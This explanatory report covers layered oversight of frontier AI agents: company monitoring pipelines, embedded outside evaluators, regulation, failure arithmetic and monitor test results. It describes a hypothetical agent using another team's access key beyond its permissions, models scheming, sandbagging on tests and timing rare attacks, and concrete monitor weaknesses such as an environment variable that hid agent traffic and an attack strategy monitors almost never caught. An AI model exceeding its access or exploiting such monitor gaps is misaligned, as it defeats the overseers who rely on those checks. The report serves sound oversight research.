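# Layered monitoring of deployed frontier AI systems: company monitors, outside evaluators, public reports and civil society

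## Who watches a deployed AI system, and what each can see

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Once a model is in use, several parties can examine what it does. The developer runs software that reads the model's activity and employs people to check what the software flags. Outside organisations test the model or inspect the company's safety work, governments receive reports, and journalists, academics and campaign groups study whatever becomes public. A monitor is any person, program or organisation that examines a model's behaviour and reports concerns. A layer is a monitor or group of monitors with its own access, incentives and audience. Layered monitoring means that several layers watch the same system at once, in the hope that one will catch what another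 misses.

### Public and internal deployment

Deployment means putting a trained model to use. In public deployment, the developer offers the model to customers or to the general public. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model in its own research, engineering and operations, and some of these models never go on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety research group Apollo Research, points out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it. During such a period, outsiders can test the model only if the company invites them.

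Stix and colleagues gave several reasons to expect weaker safeguards on systems used inside companies, though they acknowledged having almost no public evidence. Safeguards tend to reduce capability somewhat. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, even harmful ones. Concern for its reputation also gives a company more reason to protect its customers than its staff. Internal systems may also have wider permissions to read and change the company's code and to run programs on the machines that train the next model. By late 2026, there was public evidence for some of this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of newly merged code.

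An agent leaves far more to monitor than a chatbot does. A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, so the conversation is most of the record. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a code repository, and it works through a task in many steps with nobody watching. Each step can change a file, start a job or send a message to another agent. To judge what happened, a monitor needs the transcript (the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and ran), a list of the agent's permissions, and some knowledge of the systems it touched. Individual steps often look harmless. For example, an agent that opens a configuration file to look for a password leaves much the same log entry as an engineer who opens one for routine work.

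### The layers, in order of access

| Layer | What it can examine | Whom it can tell | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitors and the staff who review their flags | Transcripts, tool use, system logs, often the model's written reasoning | Security and research teams, managers | Staff can pause an agent or end a run; some monitors block single actions |
| Risk officers, internal audit, board | Summaries and incident reports; any internal document they think to ask for | Executives, directors, the authorities | A halt to a release or an internal deployment; new safeguards |
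| Outside evaluators | Anything from model outputs alone to internal systems, staff and documents | The developer; the public, within agreed terms | Nothing by right; they can publish a disagreement |
| Government bodies | Filings and summaries; more where a law gives powers to inspect | Other agencies, legislators, sometimes the public | Whatever statute allows |
| Civil society | Published reports, the public product, effects on people | Anyone | Nothing directly; it can bring pressure, complaints and lawsuits |

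The innermost layer is mostly software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory's three-stage pipeline. First, a frontier model reads each agent's activity together with its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. A second stage filters, sorts and summarises what the first has flagged. A small team of people then reads a few of the remaining cases, roughly tens a week, and can escalate them to someone with the power to act. Much of this monitoring is offline, meaning that the review happens after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* says companies do this because they worry that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) could use its access to sabotage research into its own risks.

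Three measures of how well such a monitor works are its coverage, catch rate and false-positive rate. Suppose agents complete 1,000 runs in a day and the monitor reads 900 of them, so its coverage is 90%. If ten of those 900 runs contain something harmful and the monitor flags eight, its catch rate is 80%. If it also flags nine of the 890 harmless runs, its false-positive rate is about 1%. Staff then have 17 flags to read, and more than half are false alarms despite the low false-positive rate.

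The volume of transcripts in real deployments makes this much harder. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its offline monitors process some 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform and flag about 100,000. People read about 50 of those, which is one flag in 2,000 and no more than about one transcript in a million. The filters presumably rank the worst cases highest, so a serious flag is more likely to be read than these averages suggest, but Anthropic said it had not extensively tested the summarising and human-review steps. All these figures come from what companies chose to publish.

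The people above the reviewers can change what the company does. Pistillo and colleagues find that large decisions, such as whether to release a model, still rest with humans: chief executives, chief scientists, officers responsible for the company's safety policy, and safety committees. These people can in principle ask for anything, but in practice they depend on what staff escalate and on documents such as the risk report, the developer's written case that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Internal auditors, where a company has them, check whether staff follow the company's own procedures, and the board can overrule management. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending serious or unresolved findings to bodies of this kind, and names OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples.

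Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. Their access varies more than any other layer's. According to Charnock and colleagues, most have tested models through an API, which lets them send prompts and receive answers. They can learn what the model can do this way, but nothing about how the company supervises it. An embedded evaluator works within the developer and has access to internal systems, staff and documents. This is called employee-level access when it matches the access that the developer's own risk assessors have.

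A finding from March 2026 illustrates the gap. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one environment variable (a setting a program reads at startup) made the system misclassify an internal agent's traffic, which made monitors much less likely to look at it. METR thought the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an evaluator would not have found it by sending prompts through an API.

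Some arrangements fall in between. For an early review of an Anthropic risk report, METR worked from documents, including the unredacted report and an unredacted draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. An evaluator cannot order a change. Its strongest option is to disagree publicly, as METR (2026) did in May when it wrote that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

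Government bodies have legal powers that evaluators lack, but they see little of the daily activity. California's SB 53, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Legislators can also call witnesses. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on agent incidents in September 2026. At the federal level, much remains voluntary. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed that autumn to work with independent auditors, and the new Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with them. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies report on internal agents sporadically and use different metrics,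 so officials cannot compare them.

Civil society means the non-governmental groups, academics, journalists and citizens who scrutinise companies without being engaged by them to do so. They work largely from published material and from what the systems do in the world. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes who holds which knowledge about a released system. Cloud hosts and model developers know which businesses have built on a model. The makers of applications know how people use them. Users see malfunctions. The people affected, such as a rejected job applicant, live with the result and may not know that an AI system was involved. No developer's log records that last kind of harm, which makes evidence of what systems do in the world more valuable than it may seem. Internal deployment provides no comparable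 evidence, because there are no outside users to complain.

### One incident, followed outward

In a hypothetical case, a developer has an agent fix failed tests in the software that prepares training data. The agent tries to open a storage folder but doesn't have permission. It finds another team's access key in an old configuration file, uses it to read the folder, and finishes the repair. The engineer who asked for the repair sees that the tests pass and moves on.

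The automated monitor has the first chance to catch this, if it covers the platform. It would check the finished transcript within about half an hour, based on timings that Pistillo and colleagues infer from company statements. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the key was not its own, the monitor can easily flag it. Otherwise, the monitor has to identify the key's owner from a line of login code, and the transcript may not show whose it was. The team that owns the key could also notice a login from an unfamiliar machine, if anyone there reads the access log.

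The flag must then pass the filters. No data left the company and the task was legitimate, so a program ranking flags by severity might well drop this one. If it reaches a reviewer, they need the whole transcript, the identity of the key's owner, a list of what else the key opens, and a way to find out whether somebody gave permission in a chat the monitor didn't cover. Anthropic has reported that such reviews almost always take place within a week. Urgent cases go faster, but a quick flag doesn't guarantee that the run will stop quickly. In one episode that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

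A risk officer needs to know whether other agents used keys they had not been given, and for how long. The officer also needs to know whether the folder held the results of safety tests and, if so, whether the agent could have altered them. A ticket that reads "misplaced key, now revoked" is accurate but includes none of this information.

An evaluator who tests the model through an API will never learn of the episode. An embedded evaluator could read the ticket, interview the engineer and ask for a search of older transcripts, but only if she knows the ticket exists. She therefore needs the full list of incidents, including those the company closed as minor. A state agency might find a line about the episode in a quarterly summary if the search uncovered a pattern, but otherwise it would probably find nothing. The agency would most need to know the extent of the search, because "no further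 cases" means little if staff looked at one platform out of five. The public might read about the episode months later in a risk report, perhaps with passages redacted. A redaction is material if readers would need the missing passage to judge the conclusion.

The order could have been reversed if the key had opened another company's servers. That company's security staff might then have seen the intrusion in their own logs before any reviewer at the developer reached the flag, and they would have been free to tell anyone. Charnock and colleagues list several cases from 2026 in which models under internal testing got into other organisations' systems.

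### Monitoring, evaluation and audit

People use the words "evaluation", "monitoring" and "audit" loosely. A pre-release evaluation tests the model before it is deployed. For example, researchers leave a key in a simulated workplace, run the task a few hundred times and count how often the model takes it. Monitoring looks for the same act in real work. An audit is an independent party's check of whether the company meets a stated standard, a law or a commitment of its own. If the developer has promised to review severe flags within a day, an auditor might check a sample of them to see whether staff did so. Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that law.

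A good result in testing, monitoring or auditing does not carry over to the other two. Stein and Dunlop observe that a system's performance may change in a new context or when someone connects it to other tools, and that no test can anticipate every use. Pistillo and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An evaluation held just before public release also comes too late for anything the model did inside the company in the preceding months. Monitoring avoids these problems but, at least when it runs offline, finds harm only after it has begun. A company with a poor monitor could still pass an audit if it had committed in writing to run a monitor but had not specified a catch rate. Some of the most useful outside work does not fit neatly into one category. METR, for example, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the monitoring.

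### Access against independence

The people who see most are the least independent. A reviewer on the company's staff can read the raw transcript, but she is paid by the company whose work she may have to interrupt. Outside evaluators are more independent, though they too rely on the developer's goodwill for access. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, the group takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access and tokens (free use of their models). *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that whoever controls access can in practice veto the scrutiny.

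The other tension is that the most independent observers see the least. Academics at Stanford grade developers on what they disclose, and in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* the graders could not tell which products a statement about training on user data referred to. They could only record the gap. Such gaps will persist because, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains, some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give a few outsiders access and have them report their conclusions.

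That narrows the gap in access but raises the question of independence in another form. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms as of October 2026. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic chose the evaluator. It cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Outside readers would then know that the two disagree but could not check which is right.

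## The argument for several layers of monitoring

The argument for using several monitors at once is that no monitor has both full access and full independence, and different monitors have different blind spots. How much this helps depends on how often the layers miss the same acts, which cannot be determined from the number of layers.

### The Swiss cheese model

Stix and colleagues base their recommendations for internal deployment on the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each safeguard has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, but several layered together stop most of what any one would let through. They propose three safeguards against the risk that a developer loses control of a model. The developer would extend its frontier safety policy (its written commitments on which model capabilities call for which safeguards) to models it uses only in-house. It would set rules on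 which staff and which other AI systems may use a model, and for what purpose. It would also create an oversight process to enforce both the policy and the rules. If all three safeguards fail, emergency plans agreed with the government are the last line of defence.

The picture of layered defences began with James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied the industrial disasters of the 1980s. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) observed that most of the systems involved had elaborate safety devices, and that each disaster required several failures at once. He distinguished active failures, which people at the controls commit with immediate effect, from latent failures, which designers and managers build in long before. He cites nuclear industry data that traced 180 events to 387 root causes, of which operators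 initiated only about 8%. In an AI company, a reviewer who hurriedly closes a serious flag commits an active failure, while a decision a year earlier to leave a new agent platform out of the monitor's coverage is a latent failure.

According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a diagram of overlapping planes in 1987, and James Reason added holes to them. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. When Reason (2000) presented the model to doctors in *Human error*, he stressed that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving, and that harm usually follows only when they briefly line up.

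Critics think the picture is too simple. Larouzee and Le Coze quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who objects that it assumes the barriers are independent. Reason granted that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as an image that people from different professions can share. That is a fair defence, but the model then explains why a developer might want several monitors and is not evidence that a particular set of monitors works.

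The Swiss cheese model also suits accidents better than deliberate evasion. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. An AI system with aims of its own, or a person misusing one, may search for weaknesses that let it through every layer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends overlapping layers for general-purpose AI, by analogy with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, but warns that they are unlikely to be enough alone because they focus on preventing accidents. The calculations below have the same limitation, because they average over harmful acts, and a clever opponent would choose acts that are more likely than average to escape detection.

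### How much one pipeline catches

Suppose a developer's agents commit 1,000 harmful acts. The rates in this example are invented, and each applies only to the acts that got through the previous step.

| Step | Rate | Harmful acts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the run (coverage) | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags it (catch rate) | 80% | 760 |
| Staff escalate the flag | 90% | 684 |
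| Someone with power to act reviews it in time | 80% | 547 |

The company deals with about 55% of harmful acts, although every step works at least 80% of the time. A perfect detector would raise that share only to 68%, because staff would still drop some flags and reach others too late. Raising the detector's catch rate from 80% to 95% would bring the share to 65%, and so would the same improvement in timely review. Hiring reviewers may cost less than improving the detector. If a company publishes only its catch rate, readers cannot work out the share of harmful acts it deals with.

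The other 453 acts escape at different points. The monitor never examines 50 and examines 190 without flagging them. Staff fail to escalate 76, and 137 reach the right person too late. What an outsider can add depends on where an act escapes.

### What an outside evaluator needs to see

An evaluator who receives only the company's flags can find the 76 that staff wrongly dropped and the 137 that waited too long, and she can press the company to fix its review process. But however skilled she is, she cannot find the other 240 acts, because the company never flagged them.

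Access to raw records changes this, provided the company kept records of the runs its monitor skipped. Suppose the 240 acts are spread over 1.2 million unflagged transcripts, or one in 5,000. A random sample of 5,000 transcripts would contain one harmful act on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. A sample of 50,000 would contain about ten. Sampling would find few of the individual acts, but it is a good way to learn that the monitor misses hundreds of them, which the company may not know.

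Reading 50,000 transcripts by hand is impractical, so the evaluator would have to concentrate on riskier runs, such as those of agents with wide permissions, or use her own model to read the sample. If she uses a model, she needs to know whether it misses the same things as the company's monitor.

### What a second layer adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard rule for layers that fail independently, which is to multiply their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 20% of harmful acts then miss 4% together. Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a study of techniques for making models safe. If the safeguards are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. But if they fail under exactly the same conditions, they all fail together one time in ten,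 and nine of them add nothing.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Engineers often describe the middle ground with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each layer's misses that come from a cause common to both. If each layer misses a share *m* of harmful acts, the share that both miss is roughly

βm + ((1 − β)m)²

The first term is the share of acts that both layers miss because of a shared cause, and the second is the share that both miss for separate reasons. If *m* is 20% and half of each layer's misses have a shared cause, the first term is 10% and the second is 1%. Together the layers miss about 11%, nearly three times the 4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. If the layers are identical, β is 1 and together they miss 20%.

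A third layer with the same weakness barely helps, since the 10% of acts missed for a shared reason would get past it too. The developer would do better to keep two layers and reduce the weaknesses they share. With β at a quarter, the two layers together miss about 7% of acts. Shared weaknesses also raise the combined miss rate proportionally more when the layers are good. Two monitors that each miss 1% of acts would together miss one in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but about eleven in 10,000 if a tenth of their misses had a shared cause.

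A mediocre monitor can therefore be worth adding. If it misses 40% of harmful acts, but for entirely different reasons than the company's monitor, the joint miss rate falls to 8%. A monitor that misses half as many, but shares the causes of half its misses with the company's, only lowers the joint rate to 11%. Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about research priorities. They argue that a technique that fails in different conditions from the others can deserve more effort than a more reliable one that fails when they do. This is probably the best argument for outside scrutiny, since outsiders will rarely have as much access as the company.

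### Where shared failures come from

Monitors that read the same logs will all miss any event the logs leave out. The setting METR found at Anthropic, which caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, would also have misled an outsider who relied on the same classification. Backup systems in aircraft can also fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the 1989 crash of a DC-10 with three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid. Engineers had considered a triple failure impossible, but the tail engine exploded and shrapnel cut all three. A monitoring system therefore needs at least one record that does not pass through the same software as the others, such as the login history held by the team whose access key an agent used.

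Using the same model as both worker and monitor creates another common cause of failure. In 1996, a number too large for the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer shut down both that computer and its identical backup within milliseconds of each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of a similar problem when AI models build, defend and test the same software. It cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. Using another company's model as the monitor should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test in which stacked AI safeguards failed together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict.

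The layers in the Apollo proposal share a weakness of this kind. Test results determine which safeguards a model needs and who may use it, so a model that hid its abilities during testing would weaken several layers at once. Stix and colleagues recognise that scheming, or covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend, can undermine every other assessment, so they want companies to test for it before any internal use.

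Money can have the same effect on people. Two reviewers who depend on the same company for their income may both be less thorough in examining the finding that would embarrass it most, even if they use different tools and never speak to each other.

Shared definitions of harm are harder to notice. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. According to Downer, the industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs as an instrument fault. Something similar could happen if a developer, its evaluator and a state agency all defined a serious incident as one in which data leaves the company. An agent that used another team's key to alter safety test results would then get past all three, even if each did its job as written. Civil society groups are useful partly because they bring their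 own ideas of what counts as harm.

### The 2023 proposal for external scrutiny

Some time before companies began to admit embedded evaluators, Anderljung and colleagues worked out what outside scrutiny would need. They start from the problem that users, civil society and policymakers lack information about AI models. Developers may misrepresent what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, or may avoid looking for problems. Outsiders can check developers' claims and find problems the developers missed. Anderljung and colleagues want this scrutiny to cover what a model can do, whether it reliably does what its developers and users intend, and how it affects the world.

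Its framework, ASPIRE, sets six conditions:

- **Access.** Scrutinisers need more than the finished product. They should be able to test versions without safeguards, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and examine the other software around it.
- **Searching attitude.** Fixed tests are easy to game, as Volkswagen showed when it designed cars to meet emissions limits only under test. Scrutinisers should have reasons to look for the unexpected, and legal protection when they do so in good faith.
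- **Proportionality.** Riskier and more novel models should get more scrutiny.
- **Independence.** The developer must give up some control over who the scrutinisers are and how it pays them, what they examine, what access they get, and what happens to their results.
- **Resources.** The paper recommends at least six months of outside scrutiny or adversarial testing before the release of a frontier model. It blames a rushed certification in part for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.
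- **Expertise.** No single team can know enough about software, biological weapons and social effects, so several kinds of specialist must take part.

Several of these conditions would reduce shared failure, although the paper does not present them that way. A searching attitude makes it less likely that everyone works from the same list of harms. The paper also suggests having several independent teams look for flaws in the same model and rewarding those that find them, which would help if the teams used different methods.

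The authors support the framework with arguments and comparisons with other industries, but they don't test whether scrutiny that meets all six conditions finds more. Their list of what scrutinisers should see is mostly about the model. It includes test results and training information, but not transcripts of agents working inside the company or records of how staff handled flags. An evaluator in 2026 needs both the transcripts and the records to judge a company's monitoring. The authors also accept that scrutiny changes nothing unless someone with power over the developer acts on it.

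### Objections to layering

#### Nobody feels responsible

A reviewer who knows that two other teams will look at a case may give it less attention. After the attacks of September 2001 prompted calls for more guards at American nuclear sites, Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure, partly for this reason. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security force using Sagan's three mechanisms: one fault that defeats several guards, guards who leave the work to each other, and managers who take more risks because they feel protected. The results supported two of the three, including the shared fault. This evidence comes from a simulation rather than from real guards, but the worry is reasonable.

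The reply is to give each decision a single owner. Stix and colleagues propose that one team test the model and report to an independent board, which alone decides whether the company may use it internally. Anderljung and colleagues insist that the developer remains ultimately responsible for safety even with outside scrutiny. This works well for a few large decisions, as long as nobody can overrule or disband the board. It helps less with the thousands of flags that arrive each week. Each flag needs a named person and a deadline, and the company has to check that people meet their deadlines.

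#### More layers create false confidence

Reason noticed that managers facing a bad safety record often blame careless operators and then list all the safety devices they have installed. He also thought that many layers of defence made a system harder for its operators to understand. An AI company could easily answer its critics by listing five layers of monitoring, even if all five relied on the same log. Anderljung and colleagues concede that badly designed scrutiny can create a false sense of security, and point to Enron, whose auditors failed to report continuing fraud.

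The best answer is to test the layers together as one system and count how often they all fail, an approach Downer describes for pairs of machine components. This is hard for aircraft parts, which regulators expect to fail no more than once in a billion hours, but much easier for monitors that miss one harmful act in five. In 300 staged harmful acts, two independent layers with that miss rate would both miss about 12, while two that shared half their misses would both miss about 33. A company could run such a test and publish the result. The result would apply only to the kinds of harm that someone thought to stage, and only if the model behaved as it does in real work, but readers would learn far more from it than from a list of layers.

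#### Cost and complexity

Extra layers need software and staff, and someone must decide what to do when layers disagree. The layers can also cause harm. Downer cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in America's missile-warning network nearly started nuclear wars.

False alarms are a major drawback of layering AI monitors. If two independent monitors each wrongly flag 1% of a million harmless runs, staff get almost 20,000 false alarms instead of the 10,000 they would get from one monitor. Reviewing only the runs that both monitors flag would cut the number to about 100, but staff would then miss any harmful act that either monitor missed. If each monitor catches 80% of harmful acts, staff would miss 36% of them under this rule, compared with 4% if they reviewed every run that either monitor flagged.

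Stix and colleagues answer the cost objection with tripwires, under which a company adds expensive safeguards only when its tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anderljung and colleagues make a similar point about proportionality, noting that regulators examine a changed aircraft design less closely than a new one. Tripwires are a good answer for costly restrictions but a weaker one for monitoring, because a company must already be monitoring a model to know that it has reached the dangerous level.

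#### More people hold the secrets

Giving more outsiders access increases the risk of a leak, whether deliberate or accidental. Anderljung and colleagues take this risk seriously because nobody can undo the theft of a model or the leak of a training method. They favour structured access, in which outsiders work with a model through a controlled cloud interface and never hold a copy. Stix and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and, where necessary, testing in a secure environment on the company's premises, from which evaluators cannot take anything. They would give the public only a general outline of how the company governs its internal models, partly to avoid encouraging a race between developers.

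These measures deal with much of the problem because an evaluator can judge a monitoring system without seeing the most valuable secrets. She needs transcripts, permissions and review records, but usually not the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or the details of its design. Some risk remains because transcripts can contain sensitive research. The greater danger may be a confidentiality agreement so strict that it also hides the evaluator's conclusions. Anderljung and colleagues want policymakers to stop companies from imposing unreasonable confidentiality terms, because a finding that the evaluator can share only with the developer doesn't help others decide whether to trust that developer.

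## How well companies' own monitors perform in tests

Companies test a monitor by staging harmful acts and counting how many it flags. Good monitors flag most of them. But a flag only helps if it gets past the filters and reaches someone who acts on it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough for outsiders to work out how often that happens.

### The monitoring pipeline, step by step

A monitoring pipeline starts with logging, because later steps cannot examine an action that nobody logged. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail. The report concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily in-house and offered to only a few customers.

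After activity is recorded, it is routed to the monitors that will read it. Charnock and colleagues explain that reading everything with the best model is expensive, so developers often run cheaper monitors widely and save stronger ones for riskier activity. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 for both of its monitors but gave them different amounts to read. The first read only the agent's latest output, including its reasoning, and covered all such output from the most common agent software. The second also read what came before that output. It covered everything the first monitor flagged, plus a random quarter of the steps in which those agents used tools to act. It sampled 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools.

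Although only a quarter of these steps are sampled, each comes with the history of the run, so the monitor also sees many earlier steps. If an agent takes ten steps sampled at this rate, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Sampling rates still matter a great deal for the rest of the traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report, treats them as its main finding about monitoring. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents.

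The monitor scores each transcript for suspicion, and the company chooses the score that triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful transcripts but also flags more harmless ones, so a catch rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Long transcripts make scoring harder. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, lengthened transcripts of a simulated bank transfer and found that beyond about 30,000 tokens (a little over 20,000 words), standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, monitors that saw all the reasoning and tool calls often did worse than monitors that saw less. In one coding test, a method that extracts material from the transcript before judging it raised detection of sabotage by nearly 17 percentage points.

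Filtering removes flags that look like false alarms. At Anthropic, it discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads the history, and a summarising tool then passed about 30 cases a week to a researcher. Kale and colleagues (2026) offer some support for limiting what people review in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, which found that passing only pre-flagged cases to humans improved the catch rate by 15% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

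The last step is the response. Someone at Anthropic reports the behaviour on the company's internal chat, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They may then undo the damage, search for similar cases, tighten security or change how the company trains its models.

### Monitoring customers for misuse

Developers run similar systems over their customers' conversations, but mostly to find people with harmful aims. A classifier, a model trained to recognise a particular kind of content, can block a reply before the customer sees it. Staff can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. Companies later publish some cases in threat reports, which describe misuse they have found.

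Threat reports are good evidence that a type of misuse exists and that somebody acted on it, but they include only the cases the company found, so they are a poor measure of how well the monitoring works. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

Tests by outsiders reveal more about the classifiers. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, access to non-public versions. The government testers found several kinds of weakness, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

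Classifiers can't detect misuse in traffic they don't check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in one of its own reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so finding misuse later required going back to the raw transcripts.

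Privacy promises also limit monitoring. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. A live classifier can still work, but an offline monitor has no stored conversations to review, and staff who discover a new kind of misuse can't search for earlier cases. Researchers face the same trade-off between privacy and visibility when they are the customers. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the evaluators could see models' reasoning only through a service that retained data, so they used only tasks that were already public for that part of the study.

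### What reviewers face when harm is rare

Suppose agents complete one million sessions, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag eight harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. About one flag in 1,250 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 830 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work.

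If a monitor caught all ten harmful sessions, the chance that a session flagged for review was harmful would rise only to one in 1,000. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to one in 126.

A filter can greatly reduce the number of flags that staff must review. If it discards 95% of flags but keeps four in five of the harmful ones, about 500 flags remain, six of them harmful. One person could read those in a week, but the company would now miss about four of the ten harmful sessions instead of two. If staff had time for only 50 flags, the order in which the software ranks them would matter a great deal, because 50 picked at random would include fewer than one harmful session on average.

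The 1% in this example is realistic, since Anthropic's history-reading monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. Most of those flags were presumably false alarms, but nobody can be sure without checking them.

An agent that misbehaves repeatedly gives the company more chances to notice. If each harmful act has a 60% chance of reaching a reviewer and the misses are independent, two acts have an 84% chance of producing at least one review. Anthropic relies on this idea, arguing that a model that attacked once would probably attack again. It reasons that even at the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, a model would be more likely to attack either never or at least twice than exactly once.

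The arithmetic is right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. With many opportunities, a model following that strategy has about a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking once and a 26% chance of attacking more often. If it attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it attacks only once. Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to tune its rate so precisely. This is reassuring only if the model attacks too often, because a model that attacks more rarely is more likely to attack only once if it attacks at all.

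### Tests with synthetic attacks

Companies know of too few cases of real sabotage to measure how often their monitors catch it. They test the monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. Anthropic made some by asking a helpful-only model to play a misaligned character. It took others from models it had trained to misbehave, from people who tried to beat the monitor, and from benchmarks in which an agent has a secret side task. It also reused real transcripts in which its agents had acted recklessly.

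Charnock and colleagues summarise the results as catch rates above 80%. The figure comes from Anthropic's April update, where most of the results, but not all, exceed 80%. These are some of the results for the monitor that reads the history, in the version then in use:

| Test material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark, by agents with extended reasoning | 97% |
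| Side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in a Linux benchmark | 93% |
| A deliberately hard monitoring benchmark | 87% |
| Medium-effort attacks by a METR staff member, counted by strategy | 7.5 of 10 |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| The best attack strategy the METR staff member found | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

Averaging these results would make little sense, because some rows count transcripts, others count strategies, and there are only seven real transcripts. The catch rate fell from 87% to 63% on longer versions of the hard benchmark. Anthropic's other monitor, which sees only the latest output, flagged 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning samples. In some of the samples it missed, the model considered a bad action and then rejected it. Those misses are less worrying than the figure suggests, though Anthropic would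 still have liked to catch them.

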